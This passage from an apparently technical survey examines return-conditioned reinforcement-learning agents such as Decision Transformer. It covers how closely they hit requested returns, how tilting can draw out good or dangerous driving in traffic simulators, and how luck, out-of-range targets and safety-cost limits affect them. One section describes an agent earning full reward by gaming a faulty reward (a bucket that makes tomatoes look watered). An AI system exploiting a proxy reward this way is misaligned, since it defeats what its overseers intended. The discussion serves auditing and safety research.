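Differences in training data explain much of the disagreement. All of Chen and colleagues' curves on D4RL tasks come from medium-replay data, which cover every skill level from clumsy to moderate. On the same kind of data, Tanaka and colleagues also found small errors for Decision Transformer in HalfCheetah (7.2) and Walker (8.1), the two walking tasks in which Chen and colleagues saw a near-perfect match. The large errors appear with data from a single policy, and in Ant, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

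The range of target returns tested also matters. Tanaka and colleagues, who designed Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, stayed within returns that the data contain, while Yang and Zhang asked agents trained on moderate play for everything up to an expert's return. With medium-replay data in HalfCheetah, Return-Aligned Decision Transformer had an error of 1.8 in the first test and 50.2 in the second. The scales and error measures differ, but not by enough to explain this gap. An agent that always got the same score, anywhere between 9 and 91, would have had an error smaller than 50.2, so this agent probably did much worse than its best when the target went beyond its data.

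Neither explanation fits Pong. Both groups trained on 1% of the same archive, and Tanaka and colleagues used the original code, yet they report an error of 20.4 where Chen and colleagues saw a near-perfect match. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues plotted averages, in which returns above and below the target cancel out, while Tanaka and colleagues measured the error in each episode. One can't tell whether this explains the whole difference without the individual runs.

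The evidence so far suggests that an agent achieves the return it is asked for only if its training data contain episodes with clearly different returns and its network uses the target return. A better network helps a great deal when the data are varied but much less when they aren't, unless it also has value estimates to use.

### How the number enters the network

Two papers from 2026 reconsider whether the return belongs in the token sequence. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that only the latest return-to-go matters. Each earlier one differs from it only by rewards the agent has already received, and those rewards add no information if the observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the past.

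The Decoupled Decision Transformer feeds only observations and actions through the transformer, then uses the latest return-to-go to scale and shift the transformer's output just before predicting the action. The average score in Hopper with medium data rose from 68.3 to 99.4, though most other gains were much smaller. Hiding the earlier return tokens from an ordinary Decision Transformer gave a score of only 69.1, so the Hopper gain comes mostly from the new way of supplying the latest return rather than from removing the earlier ones.

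In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (RTG stands for return-to-go), the same group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining the return with the states, either before or after the transformer. The scale-and-shift method worked best in the walking tasks but failed in a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, where a form of attention between the whole sequence of returns and the states did better. The group suggests that in the hand tasks the reward can jump after a tiny change in the hand's position, so past rewards carry information that the network can't easily get from the states. That would also explain why Return-Aligned Decision Transformer benefits from attending to earlier returns that should, in theory, be redundant.

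Neither paper reports how the achieved return varies with the requested return. The second uses one fixed target per task, which for Hopper is 7,200, more than twice the expert return of about 3,234. The higher scores show that the agents perform better when asked for a very high return. It is unknown whether they also follow requests for modest returns, and the results for value-based methods in Yang and Zhang's sweep are a reason not to assume that they do. There is some reason for optimism, because the same scale-and-shift idea did reduce the error in Return-Aligned Decision Transformer.

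### One return, many behaviours

A perfect diagonal shows how much reward the agent earns at each target, but not how it earns that reward. For example, a plot of returns can't distinguish between the delivery robot's two routes with a return of −3.

In HalfCheetah, the reward at each step is the forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A speed of 5 with a penalty of 1 gives the same reward as a speed of 4.2 with a penalty of 0.2, though the first gait might be much harder on a real machine. Similarly, an agent can score 4,000 points by running steadily or by starting slowly and then sprinting. Yang and Zhang saw their agent delay some of its reward until later in the episode.

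The curve is least informative at low targets. When Yang and Zhang stopped updating the critic during training, agents with low targets fell within the first few steps and earned almost nothing. This shows up as an error at a target of 500, but looks like excellent control at a target near zero. Telling a fall from slow walking requires watching the runs or recording the speed.

A target return can sometimes be used to select a particular behaviour. Yang and Zhang used Q-ALIGN DT, trained only on ordinary HalfCheetah returns, to make the simulated cheetah run at chosen speeds. They tried 40 targets around the expected return for the slowest speed and 40 around that for the fastest, kept the best target for each, and interpolated for the speeds between. The agent scored −142 on average over 200 steps, where 0 would be perfect, while Decision Transformer scored −765 with the same procedure.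 The method works because speed makes up most of the reward, and it required extra runs to measure the speed.

Auditors can also record whatever else concerns them during the sweep, such as falls, collisions, effort or entries into forbidden rooms, and plot each against the target. Pei and colleagues did this in a simulated clinic, running each treatment policy 1,000 times and counting adverse events alongside the clinical return. Some newer agents accept a limit on such a quantity as a separate input, which an auditor can sweep in the same way.

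## Can conditioning bring out good and bad behaviour on purpose?

A user who sets a target return has to know which returns are good and which are possible. With *exponential tilting*, the user chooses only a direction and a strength. The network predicts how likely each return is in the current situation, and the program shifts that prediction toward higher or lower returns before the agent acts. Researchers have used this method to get expert play from a network trained mostly on worse play, and bad driving from a network trained mostly on ordinary driving.

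### How tilting works

Besides the action probabilities π(a | s, R), the network learns P(R | s), the distribution of returns-to-go in situation s. At each step:

1. The network predicts a probability for every possible return.
2. The program multiplies each probability by exp(κR), where κ (kappa) is the tilt that the user has chosen, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. The program draws a return from this tilted distribution.
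4. The network predicts an action given that return, and the program executes it.

Suppose the network predicts returns of 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities of 5%, 80% and 15%. With κ = −0.5, the program multiplies the probabilities by 1, 0.082 and 0.0067. The products sum to 0.117, so the chance of drawing 0 is 0.05 / 0.117, or 43%.

| Return | Predicted | κ = −0.5 | κ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 43% | 0.2% |
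| 5 | 80% | 56% | 30% |
| 10 | 15% | 1% | 69% |

The agent's actions usually change less than this. For a perfectly fitted network, Bayes' rule gives

π(a | s, κ) = β(a | s) × E[exp(κR) | s, a] / E[exp(κR) | s]

where β is the behaviour policy and E is an average over the recorded episodes. Say that 10% of the recorded drivers in this situation did something careless, and that returns of 0, 5 and 10 followed in 32%, 62% and 6% of those cases. With κ = −0.5, the average of exp(κR) is 0.371 after the careless action and 0.117 overall, so the probability of the careless action rises from 10% to 32%. With κ = 0 the fraction equals 1, and the agent simply imitates its data.

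A strong tilt can make a very rare return the most likely one. If the predicted chance of a 0 were 0.01% instead of 5%, a κ of −2 would raise it to 72%. But the network would have been trained on hardly any examples of what to do when given that return.

### Multi-Game Decision Transformer: asking for expert play

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used tilting to make a single network play 41 Atari games well. For each game, they took a million steps of play from each of 50 stages in each of two training runs of a conventional reinforcement-learning agent. The resulting 4.1 billion unfiltered steps range from beginner to expert play.

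A network that imitates such a mixture plays like the mixture. Setting a high target return by hand would mean finding a suitable number for every game. In *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Xu and Lee (2022) call this non-trivial and hard to scale. Lee and colleagues therefore placed the return after the observation at each step, so the network could learn to predict it from what was on the screen. During play, the program draws a new return at every step instead of subtracting rewards from a fixed target, so after a bad start the return reflects what the network predicts is still possible.

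Lee and colleagues used κ = 10 in every game, which has a weaker effect than the number suggests because they first rescaled the returns from a range of −20 to 100 to between 0 and 1. Each extra point on the original scale multiplies a return's probability by about 1.09, compared with 1.65 in the example above. Values of κ can't be compared across papers that use different scales for returns.

With tilting, the agent averaged 126% of human performance, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. The play in the training data scored 101% on the same measure. Lee and colleagues also trained a clone with the same architecture but no returns. The tilted agent beat the clone in 31 of the 41 games, including Seaquest (5,174 points against 1,176) and Breakout (291 against 186), but lost in others such as Bank Heist (5 against 63). In some games, the tilted agent's three best runs also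 beat the best score in the training data.

The clone is a separate network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tilt, whereas running the same network with κ = 0 would. The exact formula doesn't seem to matter much, though. Lee and colleagues got about equally good results by drawing 128 returns from the untilted prediction and keeping the highest. The benefit came from asking for a return that was high but still plausible.

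Training on the poor play also helped. A smaller version of the agent did better when trained on all the episodes than when trained only on the best tenth, and it also beat a behavioural clone of that tenth. This matters to an auditor because developers have a performance reason to keep bad behaviour in the training data, and a different tilt might bring it out, though Lee and colleagues tilted only towards high returns.

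### CtRL-Sim: separate tilts for separate rewards

*CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) tilted a model towards both good and bad driving. The model controls the other vehicles in traffic simulations that developers use to test self-driving software. These tests need some bad drivers, but recordings of real traffic contain mostly ordinary driving.

The researchers took about 134,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and ran them through a simulator with realistic physics. For every tenth of a second, they worked out each vehicle's acceleration and steering and gave it three rewards:

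- The goal reward is 1 if the vehicle comes within a metre of the place where the real one ended up.
- The vehicle reward is −10 for a collision with another vehicle, plus up to 1 point for keeping a distance from the nearest one.
- The road-edge reward is −10 for hitting the edge of the road, plus up to 1 point for keeping away from it.

The network predicts a separate distribution of returns for each of three rewards, and the user sets a separate κ for each. At every step the program draws one return per reward, and the network predicts an action from all three. A user can therefore ask for a driver who reaches the goal but gets too close to others, which a single total return can't specify.

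The requests can still interfere with each other. The program draws each return from its own distribution, so the resulting combination may be rare in the data. When Rowe and colleagues wanted many collisions, they found it useful to tilt the goal reward downwards as well, because a vehicle that doesn't have to reach its destination has more freedom to collide.

To test the control, they let the model drive one vehicle for eight seconds in each of 1,000 scenes, while all the others repeated their recorded movements. They chose vehicles whose goal lay within 10 metres of another moving vehicle, and varied one κ at a time from −25 to 25. As κ rose, the vehicle collided and left the road less often and reached its goal more often, with few reversals in these trends.

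Tilting upwards had a smaller effect. In another test, where the model drove up to eight vehicles per scene, a κ of +10 on all three rewards reduced collisions from 5.8% to 5.3% and departures from the road from 11.8% to 11.0%. Even the recorded driving left the road 10.7% of the time when replayed in this simulator. A positive tilt can improve little if most of the data are already good.

Very strong negative tilts made the driving implausible. At κ = −50 for the vehicle reward, one vehicle moved erratically, and Rowe and colleagues recommend staying between −25 and 25. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) similarly warns that extreme return targets can produce driving that makes sense within the simulator but matches no observed human pattern.

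### Half an hour of fine-tuning

Rowe and colleagues then trained the same model a little further on scenarios designed to cause collisions. They generated 3,577 scenarios with CAT, an existing method that picks one vehicle's path before the run begins. The path must be plausible according to a motion predictor and likely to cross the path of the vehicle under test. About 60% of the scenarios ended in a collision. The researchers mixed the generated scenarios with an equal number of ordinary scenes. The extra training took 30 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 20 hours on four for the original training.

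At κ = −25, the fine-tuned model caused 2.1 times as many collisions as the base model and left the road 1.8 times as often. In a second experiment, each model drove against a planner, a program standing in for the self-driving software under test. The planner was a copy of the base model with a positive tilt. The table shows how often the two vehicles collided in 1,000 scenes.

| Opponent | κ | Collisions with the planner |
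|---|---|---|
| Base model | +10 | 8.7% |
| Base model | −10 | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | +50 | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | +10 | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | −10 | 33.8% |
| CAT | None | 61.4% |

Changing the tilt from +10 to −10 raised the collision rate by only 1.3 percentage points in the base model, but by 15.3 points after fine-tuning. CAT caused more collisions than either model, but its vehicles can't react to the planner or be made more or less aggressive. In a study, 24 participants judged the CtRL-Sim driver more realistic in 123 pairs of videos and the CAT driver more realistic in 69, with 79 ties.

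The timing of the request also mattered. Without a tilt, the fine-tuned model collided in 14.5% of the scenes with replayed traffic. A κ of −10 raised this to 28.9% when applied from the start, but only to 18.2% when applied to the last four seconds. The late tilt made vehicles miss their goals almost as often as the full one did. Rowe and colleagues suggest that a vehicle can avoid its goal at the last moment, whereas a collision may need preparation. An auditor who changes the request only late in an episode could therefore underestimate behaviour that takes time to set up.

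### Did fine-tuning teach the collisions or uncover them?

The jump from 10.0% to 33.8% may have happened because fine-tuning taught the model to cause collisions that it couldn't cause before. Or the base model may already have been able to cause them, and tilting understated how readily it could.

The first explanation fits the training data, which contained few collisions before CAT supplied about 2,100. Fine-tuning also changed more than the model's response to negative tilts. With κ = +10, the fine-tuned model collided with the planner more often than the base model did with κ = −10, and even κ = +50 didn't reduce its collisions to the base model's level. Rowe and colleagues say that the fine-tuned model largely keeps its ability to drive well, and a positive tilt did remove most of the extra collisions. But its ordinary driving had become more dangerous, which shows that fine-tuning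 changed what the model tends to do, though the base model might have been capable of the same manoeuvres.

Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. They had the base model generate its own bad examples, using random tilts between −25 and 0. They kept 5,000 scenarios with a collision between vehicles and 5,000 in which the vehicle hit the road edge, and fine-tuned the base model on those and a much larger number of ordinary scenes. The fine-tuned model was about as controllable as the one trained on CAT's collisions. Since every bad example had come from the base model, it could already produce these behaviours, and fine-tuning made them easier to bring out.

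Tilting alone may have had such a weak effect because collisions were rare in the original data. The program can draw a very low return at every step, but a network trained on few examples of what leads to such a return may still predict fairly ordinary driving.

For collisions in general, the second explanation is therefore at least partly right. CAT may also have taught particular manoeuvres that the base model would almost never perform, which one could check by looking for them in many more runs of the base model. Either way, the curve from a tilt sweep is a poor guide to how often the model could cause collisions after a small change to its weights. The base model's collision rate at κ = −10 was 10%, and half an hour of training more than tripled that rate.

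### Scenario Dreamer: a more specific reward

A year later, the same group used a modified CtRL-Sim to drive the traffic in *Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2025), a simulator that generates its own road layouts and starting positions. The new reward concerns only the vehicle under test, with −10 for a collision with it and up to 1 point for keeping a distance. The model now predicts the return over the next two seconds instead of the rest of the episode, which the researchers found gave better control.

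Without any fine-tuning on staged collisions, this model hit a simple rule-based planner in 4.9% of runs with κ = +10 and in 11.9% with κ = −50. The base CtRL-Sim's rates differed less, at 8.7% and 10.0%. The two tests used different planners, scenes and tilts, so the new reward may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn a wider range of behaviour from ordinary driving records than the base CtRL-Sim showed. The negative tilt made the vehicles' acceleration less realistic but hardly affected their speeds or the distances between them.

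The effect was smaller against a planner trained by reinforcement learning. On generated routes of 100 metres, this planner collided in 52.8% of runs when the traffic had a positive tilt and in 59.0% when it had a negative one. Lengthening the routes from 55 to 100 metres while keeping the tilt positive raised the collision rate more, from 33.8% to 52.8%. An auditor who varied only κ would have missed this larger effect.

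### Some rewards are easier to steer than others

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, also steer simulated traffic by separate rewards, but with a different method. They turn each recorded vehicle's returns for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration into four preference values, and train a network to generate driving from them. The user can then set one preference and leave the others unspecified.

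The returns for speed and acceleration rose by 8.2 and 8.8, while those for safety and road rose by only 0.7 and 0.6, although part of this gap may reflect the different scales of the rewards. Lu and colleagues had predicted this order. Every moment of driving gives evidence of a driver's speed, but collisions are rare and depend on the situation, so the records contain much less information about who drives safely. This is a problem for audits, which often look for such rare events.

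A strong response can also be misleading. The speed reward penalises high speeds, so an agent can earn a high return by barely moving. In an early version of the model, 76% of the steered vehicles stalled, and the speed return rose about six times as much as in the final version. In the final version, the vehicles kept 95% of their recorded speed.

The request to stay on the road failed in a different way. Steering improved the return that Lu and colleagues used for training, which compares each vehicle with what is usual in similar surroundings, but the vehicles did slightly worse than without steering on a direct measure of leaving the road.

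## When does a high target return produce worse behaviour?

Asking a return-conditioned agent for more reward can make it earn less. Sometimes the agent copies actions that succeeded in the training data only by luck. In other cases the target is higher than any return in the data, so training doesn't determine how the network responds. If the reward measures the wrong thing, a high target can also cause harm even when the agent earns the return the user asked for.

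### Luck in the records

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always returns 5. The gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10, so its average return is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. With a target of 5, the agent takes the safe action and gets 5. Raising the target to 10 makes it gamble every time, because only the gamble ever led to a return of 10, and its average return falls to −8.

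More data doesn't help, because the network's prediction is already correct, since everyone who got 10 had gambled. But the user needs to know how often a gamble leads to 10, which the network isn't predicting. A target of −10 also produces the gamble, so asking for the worst return leads to the same behaviour as asking for the best.

Exponential tilting has the same weakness. If the log contains both actions equally often, imitation averages a return of −1.5. A tilt of κ = 0.2 raises the average to 1.9, but κ = 0.5 lowers it to −2.1 and κ = 1 to −7.2, because a stronger tilt gives more weight to the rare win and almost none to the losses.

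In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in a driving simulation. One car follows another and earns reward for distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. The leading car speeds away half the time and brakes hard at the last moment the other half, and the follower can't tell in advance which it will do. The training data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

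| Driver | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain clone | 58.0 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the agent crashed every time the leading car braked. The highest returns in the log came from drivers who kept going fast and happened to follow a car that did the same.

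The effect was less clear in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. On one set of town routes, the agent with the highest target succeeded in 92.0% of runs and the clone in 95.3%, a gap smaller than the spread between training runs. On a harder benchmark, the agent scored 63.4 with the highest target and 70.4 with a tuned one, compared with 51.7 for the clone. A high target therefore selects for both skill and luck, in a balance that depends on the data.

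### Separating luck from choice

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves which goals a return-conditioned agent can reach reliably, given unlimited data and a perfect network. The goal must occur in the data, and knowing that an episode reached it must give no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 10 in the gamble doesn't meet the second condition, because it occurs only when the gamble succeeded.

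Their method, ESPER, replaces the returns with numbers that pass the test:

1. A network assigns each recorded episode to a cluster. Its training favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network predict the environment's next state.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

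In the example, winning and losing gambles would share a cluster with an average of −8, while safe choices would have an average of 5. The number 10 would no longer appear in the training data.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks in which the best possible average return is 1. In the gambling task, one action always returns 1, another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, and a third is worse. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to use the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the data comes from a player who always plays there. In a simplified version of the game 2048, the agent earns 1 point for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) as the value-based comparison.

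| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text reports only 0.2 for Decision Transformer in Connect Four, which conflicts with the table but is also well below ESPER's result. In the game 2048, training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's achieved returns closer to its targets.

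ESPER assumes that a network can learn to predict the environment reasonably well and that training on two opposing goals will settle into sensible clusters. Paster and colleagues warn that final performance can vary with the clustering. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) add in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER ignores randomness in the reward. If a gamble's outcome affected only the reward and not the next state, ESPER could still separate wins from losses. It can also blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return.

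Dichotomy of Control drops the return as an input. A network compresses the next 20 steps of each recorded episode into a code z, and the policy learns to predict actions from z. Training enforces two conditions:

MI(rₜ; z | hₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | hₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI (mutual information) measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Given the history hₜ and the action aₜ, the code must reveal nothing more about the coming reward or state, so it can describe what the agent will do but not whether the agent will be lucky. At run time, the program draws many codes, estimates the average return for each with another network, and uses the code with the highest estimate. An auditor could instead pick codes with low estimates to look for bad behaviour.

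Yang and colleagues prove that the estimated return equals the true average if the environment behaves as it did in the data, the networks fit perfectly, the two equations hold exactly, and the code occurs in the data. In practice, training only penalises violations of the equations.

"Dichotomy of Control" tested its method on a problem from Brandfonbrener and colleagues that no choice of target return can solve. A good action scores 1 point 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the logged episodes. A bad action scores 1 point 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Each action therefore succeeds in 9% of all episodes, so an agent given a target of 1 chooses between them at random and averages 0.5. A target of 0 gives a lower average. The paper's method came close to the best possible average of 0.9.

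In other tasks, Dichotomy of Control's advantage over Decision Transformer depended on the quality of the training data. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid and sometimes slips sideways, Yang and colleagues mixed random actions into a trained agent's play. With 30% random actions, Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. With 70%, Decision Transformer hardly beat plain behavioural cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

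### When conditioning on success is safe

In the 90%-and-10% problem, a target of 1 still brought a large improvement over imitating the log, which would average only 0.18. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that the agent never succeeds less often than the behaviour policy if every episode either succeeds or fails and the network exactly matches the actions in successful episodes.

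The relative improvement from changing one decision equals

I = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their average)²

where the behaviour policy's probabilities weight both quantities. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, I is 0.0001, and conditioning raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Russo concludes that exact success conditioning errs by changing too little.

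The gamble doesn't contradict the theorem, because with a target of exactly 10, a return of 5 counts as a failure just as −10 does. Russo describes a fairer definition of success, which rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gamble, −10 becomes 0, 5 becomes 0.75 and 10 becomes 1, so the safe action succeeds 75% of the time and the gamble 10%. If the log contains both actions equally often, the agent now plays safe in 88% of runs and averages 3.5, up from −1.5. This definition requires knowing the range of possible returns, and the agent still earns less than the 5 it would get by always playing safe.

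Users often define success as a return above some threshold instead. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions with returns between 0 and 1. One action reliably returns about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold helps at first, because the reliable action passes it most often. But the reliable action exceeds a threshold of 0.99 only about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a typical volatile action. At that threshold, the agent does slightly worse than if it chose at random. The loss is small only because no volatile action averages less than 0.5.

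### Targets above anything in the data

If no recorded episode earned the target return, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for the probability of an action given that return. The training loss counts errors only for returns that occurred, so two networks can fit the data equally well and do opposite things when the target is higher than any recorded return.

Suppose a log of simulated driving contains returns from 0 to 5, and the throttle setting is always a tenth of the return. With a target of 8, a network that extends this linear relationship sets the throttle to 0.8, while one whose output levels off after 5 keeps it at 0.5. A throttle of 0.8 might earn 8 points or send the car off the road, and we can't tell which from the log because it contains no throttle settings above 0.5.

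Users still set high targets because they often want better performance than their data contain. Wang and colleagues say the general practice is to set the initial target above the theoretical maximum return, but warn that an excessively high target harms performance. Users who set the target to an expert's return for every dataset also avoid searching for the best target by running the agent, which may be costly or dangerous.

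In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared Decision Transformer with the memoryless two-layer network from *RvS*, and gave both an expert's return as the target. The HalfCheetah scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Training data | Two-layer network | Two-layer network, repaired | Decision Transformer |
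|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Medium-expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 |

The two-layer network collapsed on the two datasets that lack expert play, while Decision Transformer levelled off near the best play it had seen. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was stable because its attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar return token. They tested this by merging the return and the state into a single token, so that the network couldn't ignore the return. The modified agent followed the target closely within the range of returns in the data and got worse quickly beyond that range.

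A plateau in performance at high targets may therefore mean only that the agent has stopped using the target. This may also explain why redesigning an agent to follow its target more closely can worsen its behaviour when the target exceeds the returns in its training data, as happened with Return-Aligned Decision Transformer in HalfCheetah.

How far the target return is from the training data also seems to matter. In Walker with medium data, the two-layer network scored 73.3 when asked for an expert's return, about as well as the repaired version. Agents trained on medium data score about 70 in Walker but about 42 in HalfCheetah, so an expert's return is closer to the data in Walker.

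The repair trains the network on examples of excessive targets. During training, the program takes the best 5% of episodes, raises their returns-to-go by random amounts to at least the highest return in the data, and penalises the network for departing from the recorded actions. It also trains more often on high-return episodes. The network thus learns to copy the best episodes when the target is too high. This assumes that those episodes succeeded through skill. In the gamble, they would all be lucky wins, so the repair would teach the agent to gamble whenever the target was too high.

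Target returns above those in the data sometimes work, as in Seaquest. For this to happen, the target must still affect the network, the trend the network has learned must continue in a useful direction, and the environment must allow a higher return. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) suggests a further limit. It finds Decision Transformer weak at identifying an action better than any recorded in a given state, an ability it distinguishes from trajectory stitching. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question whether strong performance beyond the data is achievable in general.

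An auditor can look at individual runs to help tell whether an agent is relying on luck or has a target outside the data. An agent that relies on luck reaches its target occasionally, about one time in ten in the gamble, and misses badly otherwise, while an agent with an unattainable target never reaches it.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

When the reward is badly specified, an agent can achieve every target return it is given and still behave worse as the target rises. In one test environment, an agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each one that looks watered. If it puts a bucket on its head, all the tomatoes look watered, so it earns the full reward whether or not it has watered them.

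Imagine a log of 1,000 episodes. In 990 of them the agent waters tomatoes and earns up to 8 points, and in the other ten it wears a bucket that makes every tomato look watered and earns 10. A perfectly fitted agent waters tomatoes when given a target of 8, but wears the bucket in every run when given a target of 10, although this happened in only 1% of the log. Because it hits both targets, a plot of achieved return against target return would still show a perfect diagonal.

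Russo gives a formula for how much conditioning on such a proxy reward improves the true objective at a given decision, compared with conditioning on the true reward:

improvement with proxy / improvement with true reward = √(I′ / I) × correlation

I is the quantity defined above, I′ is the same quantity for the proxy, and the correlation shows whether actions that do well on the true reward also do well on the proxy. If the correlation is high, a proxy that separates actions sharply can help more than the true reward. If the correlation is negative, sharper separation does more damage.

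### Does imitation keep behaviour familiar?

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay on agents like Decision Transformer, argues that they should be safer than agents that directly maximise a reward. If people never knock over vases in the training data, an agent that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if the reward ignores vases. Exploiting a faulty reward would also be unfamiliar, and so unlikely. The essay presents this argument as a suggestive sketch that needs testing, for example by checking whether such agents discover a known exploit in Qbert that gives unlimited points.

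Bayes' rule supports part of this argument and shows where it weakens. No return can follow an action more than 100% of the time, so for a perfectly fitted agent

π(a | s, R) ≤ β(a | s) / P(R | s)

The rarer the requested return, the more an action's probability can rise above its frequency in the log. If half the recorded episodes earned that return, an action taken 1% of the time in the log can rise to 2% at most. If only 1% of episodes earned it, the same action can rise to 100%, as in the bucket example. The essay favours setting the target at a percentile of past returns, such as the 95th. Asking for any return in the top 5% would make an action at most twenty times as likely. The essay expresses more caution about exponential tilting.

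The argument also depends on whose behaviour the agent imitates. In the essay, the demonstrators are careful humans, but the Atari records for Decision Transformer and most of Gato's control data came from reinforcement-learning agents. If one of those agents had found an exploit, the exploit would appear in its log with a high score. In the driving simulation above, some of the recorded controllers crashed, so the training data included crashes.

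Experiments with targets above the data give mixed results. The essay accepts that unfamiliar inputs might produce novel behaviour, but notes that image and text generators tend to give normal-looking output even for nonsense prompts. Decision Transformer's plateau fits this pattern, but the two-layer network's score of 16.2 in HalfCheetah does not, because nearly all the episodes in its training data had much higher returns. The score of −0.4 with medium-replay data is weaker evidence of novel behaviour, because that data includes clumsy play from early in training.

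An agent can drift into unfamiliar situations during a run even when its target return is ordinary. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) used a separate network to predict each next state as Decision Transformer moved through a simulated maze. As the run went on, the prediction errors more often exceeded the range normal for held-out training data, and they stayed high for long stretches. The agent's small deviations had built up into histories unlike any in the data, and persistent errors came before a fall in returns. An auditor who stops each run early would therefore see more familiar behaviour than a user who lets the agent continue.

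## Can a safety limit be part of the request, and does the agent keep to it?

A return-conditioned agent can meet its target and still do unwanted things, because the reward doesn't account for them. One remedy is to record unwanted events separately, as a *safety cost*, and tell the agent how much it may incur. In one common test, a simulated drone earns reward for flying in a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a smaller safe region. A limit of 20 allows it up to 20 steps outside that region per episode.

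### Two targets in one request

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds a second target, for safety cost, to Decision Transformer. At each step the network receives the return-to-go, the cost-to-go (the safety cost still to come), the state and the recent history. Suppose the user asks for 80 points of reward at a cost of 10. If the agent earns 3 points and incurs a cost of 1 in the first step, the program subtracts both, so the next return-to-go is 77 and the next cost-to-go is 9.

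Nothing in this loop stops the agent when the cost allowance runs out. The cost target only affects a prediction, and Bayes' rule applies to the return and cost targets together as it did to the return target alone. Given a cost target of 10, a perfectly fitted agent therefore imitates episodes with a cost of exactly 10, even though the user would be just as happy with a cost of 4.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a basic flaw, since a return is a target and a cost limit is a ceiling. They delete every episode that exceeds the limit. In each remaining episode, they add the unused allowance to every cost-to-go. With a limit of 20, the costs-to-go of an episode that cost 5 start at 20 and end at 15, so a starting value of 20 means "at most 20". Their agent's average cost stayed within the limit on 35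 of 38 tasks.

The relabelling works for only one limit, so a new limit requires new training. It also removes the unsafe episodes that an unusual request might otherwise lead the agent to imitate. Constrained Decision Transformer learns from unsafe episodes, so an operator who enters a limit of 80 instead of 8 may get unsafe behaviour.

### When the two targets conflict

Suppose no recorded episode with a cost of 10 or less earned more than 60 points. The data then contains no example that matches a request for 80 points at a cost of 10. The agent might earn 80 and break the limit, or keep to the limit and earn less, and ordinary training doesn't determine which. Users can easily make such requests because they tend to set high target returns.

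Liu and colleagues add artificial examples of impossible requests to the training data:

1. The program draws a cost limit at random, and a return higher than any recorded episode earned at that cost.
2. It finds the recorded episode that earned the most without exceeding the limit.
3. It copies this episode and raises the returns-to-go and costs-to-go so that they begin at the requested pair.

Suppose a request asks for 80 points within a cost limit of 10, but the best safe episode earned 60 points at a cost of 8. The program copies that episode, adding 20 to each return-to-go and 2 to each cost-to-go but leaving the actions unchanged. The network thus learns to answer an impossible request with the best safe behaviour in the data. As with returns, luck can mislead it, because a reckless episode that happened to go well looks both safe and high-scoring. Liu and colleagues therefore filter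 out unusual combinations of high reward and low cost, and copy from several episodes near the best one.

The table shows their results on five simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10. It lists costs as multiples of that limit, so any value above 1 is a violation.

| Agent | Average reward | Average cost | Cost on worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
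| Same, without the artificial examples | 85.0 | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Same, without randomness in its actions | 86.0 | 4.55 | 17.53 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 4.42 | 11.83 |
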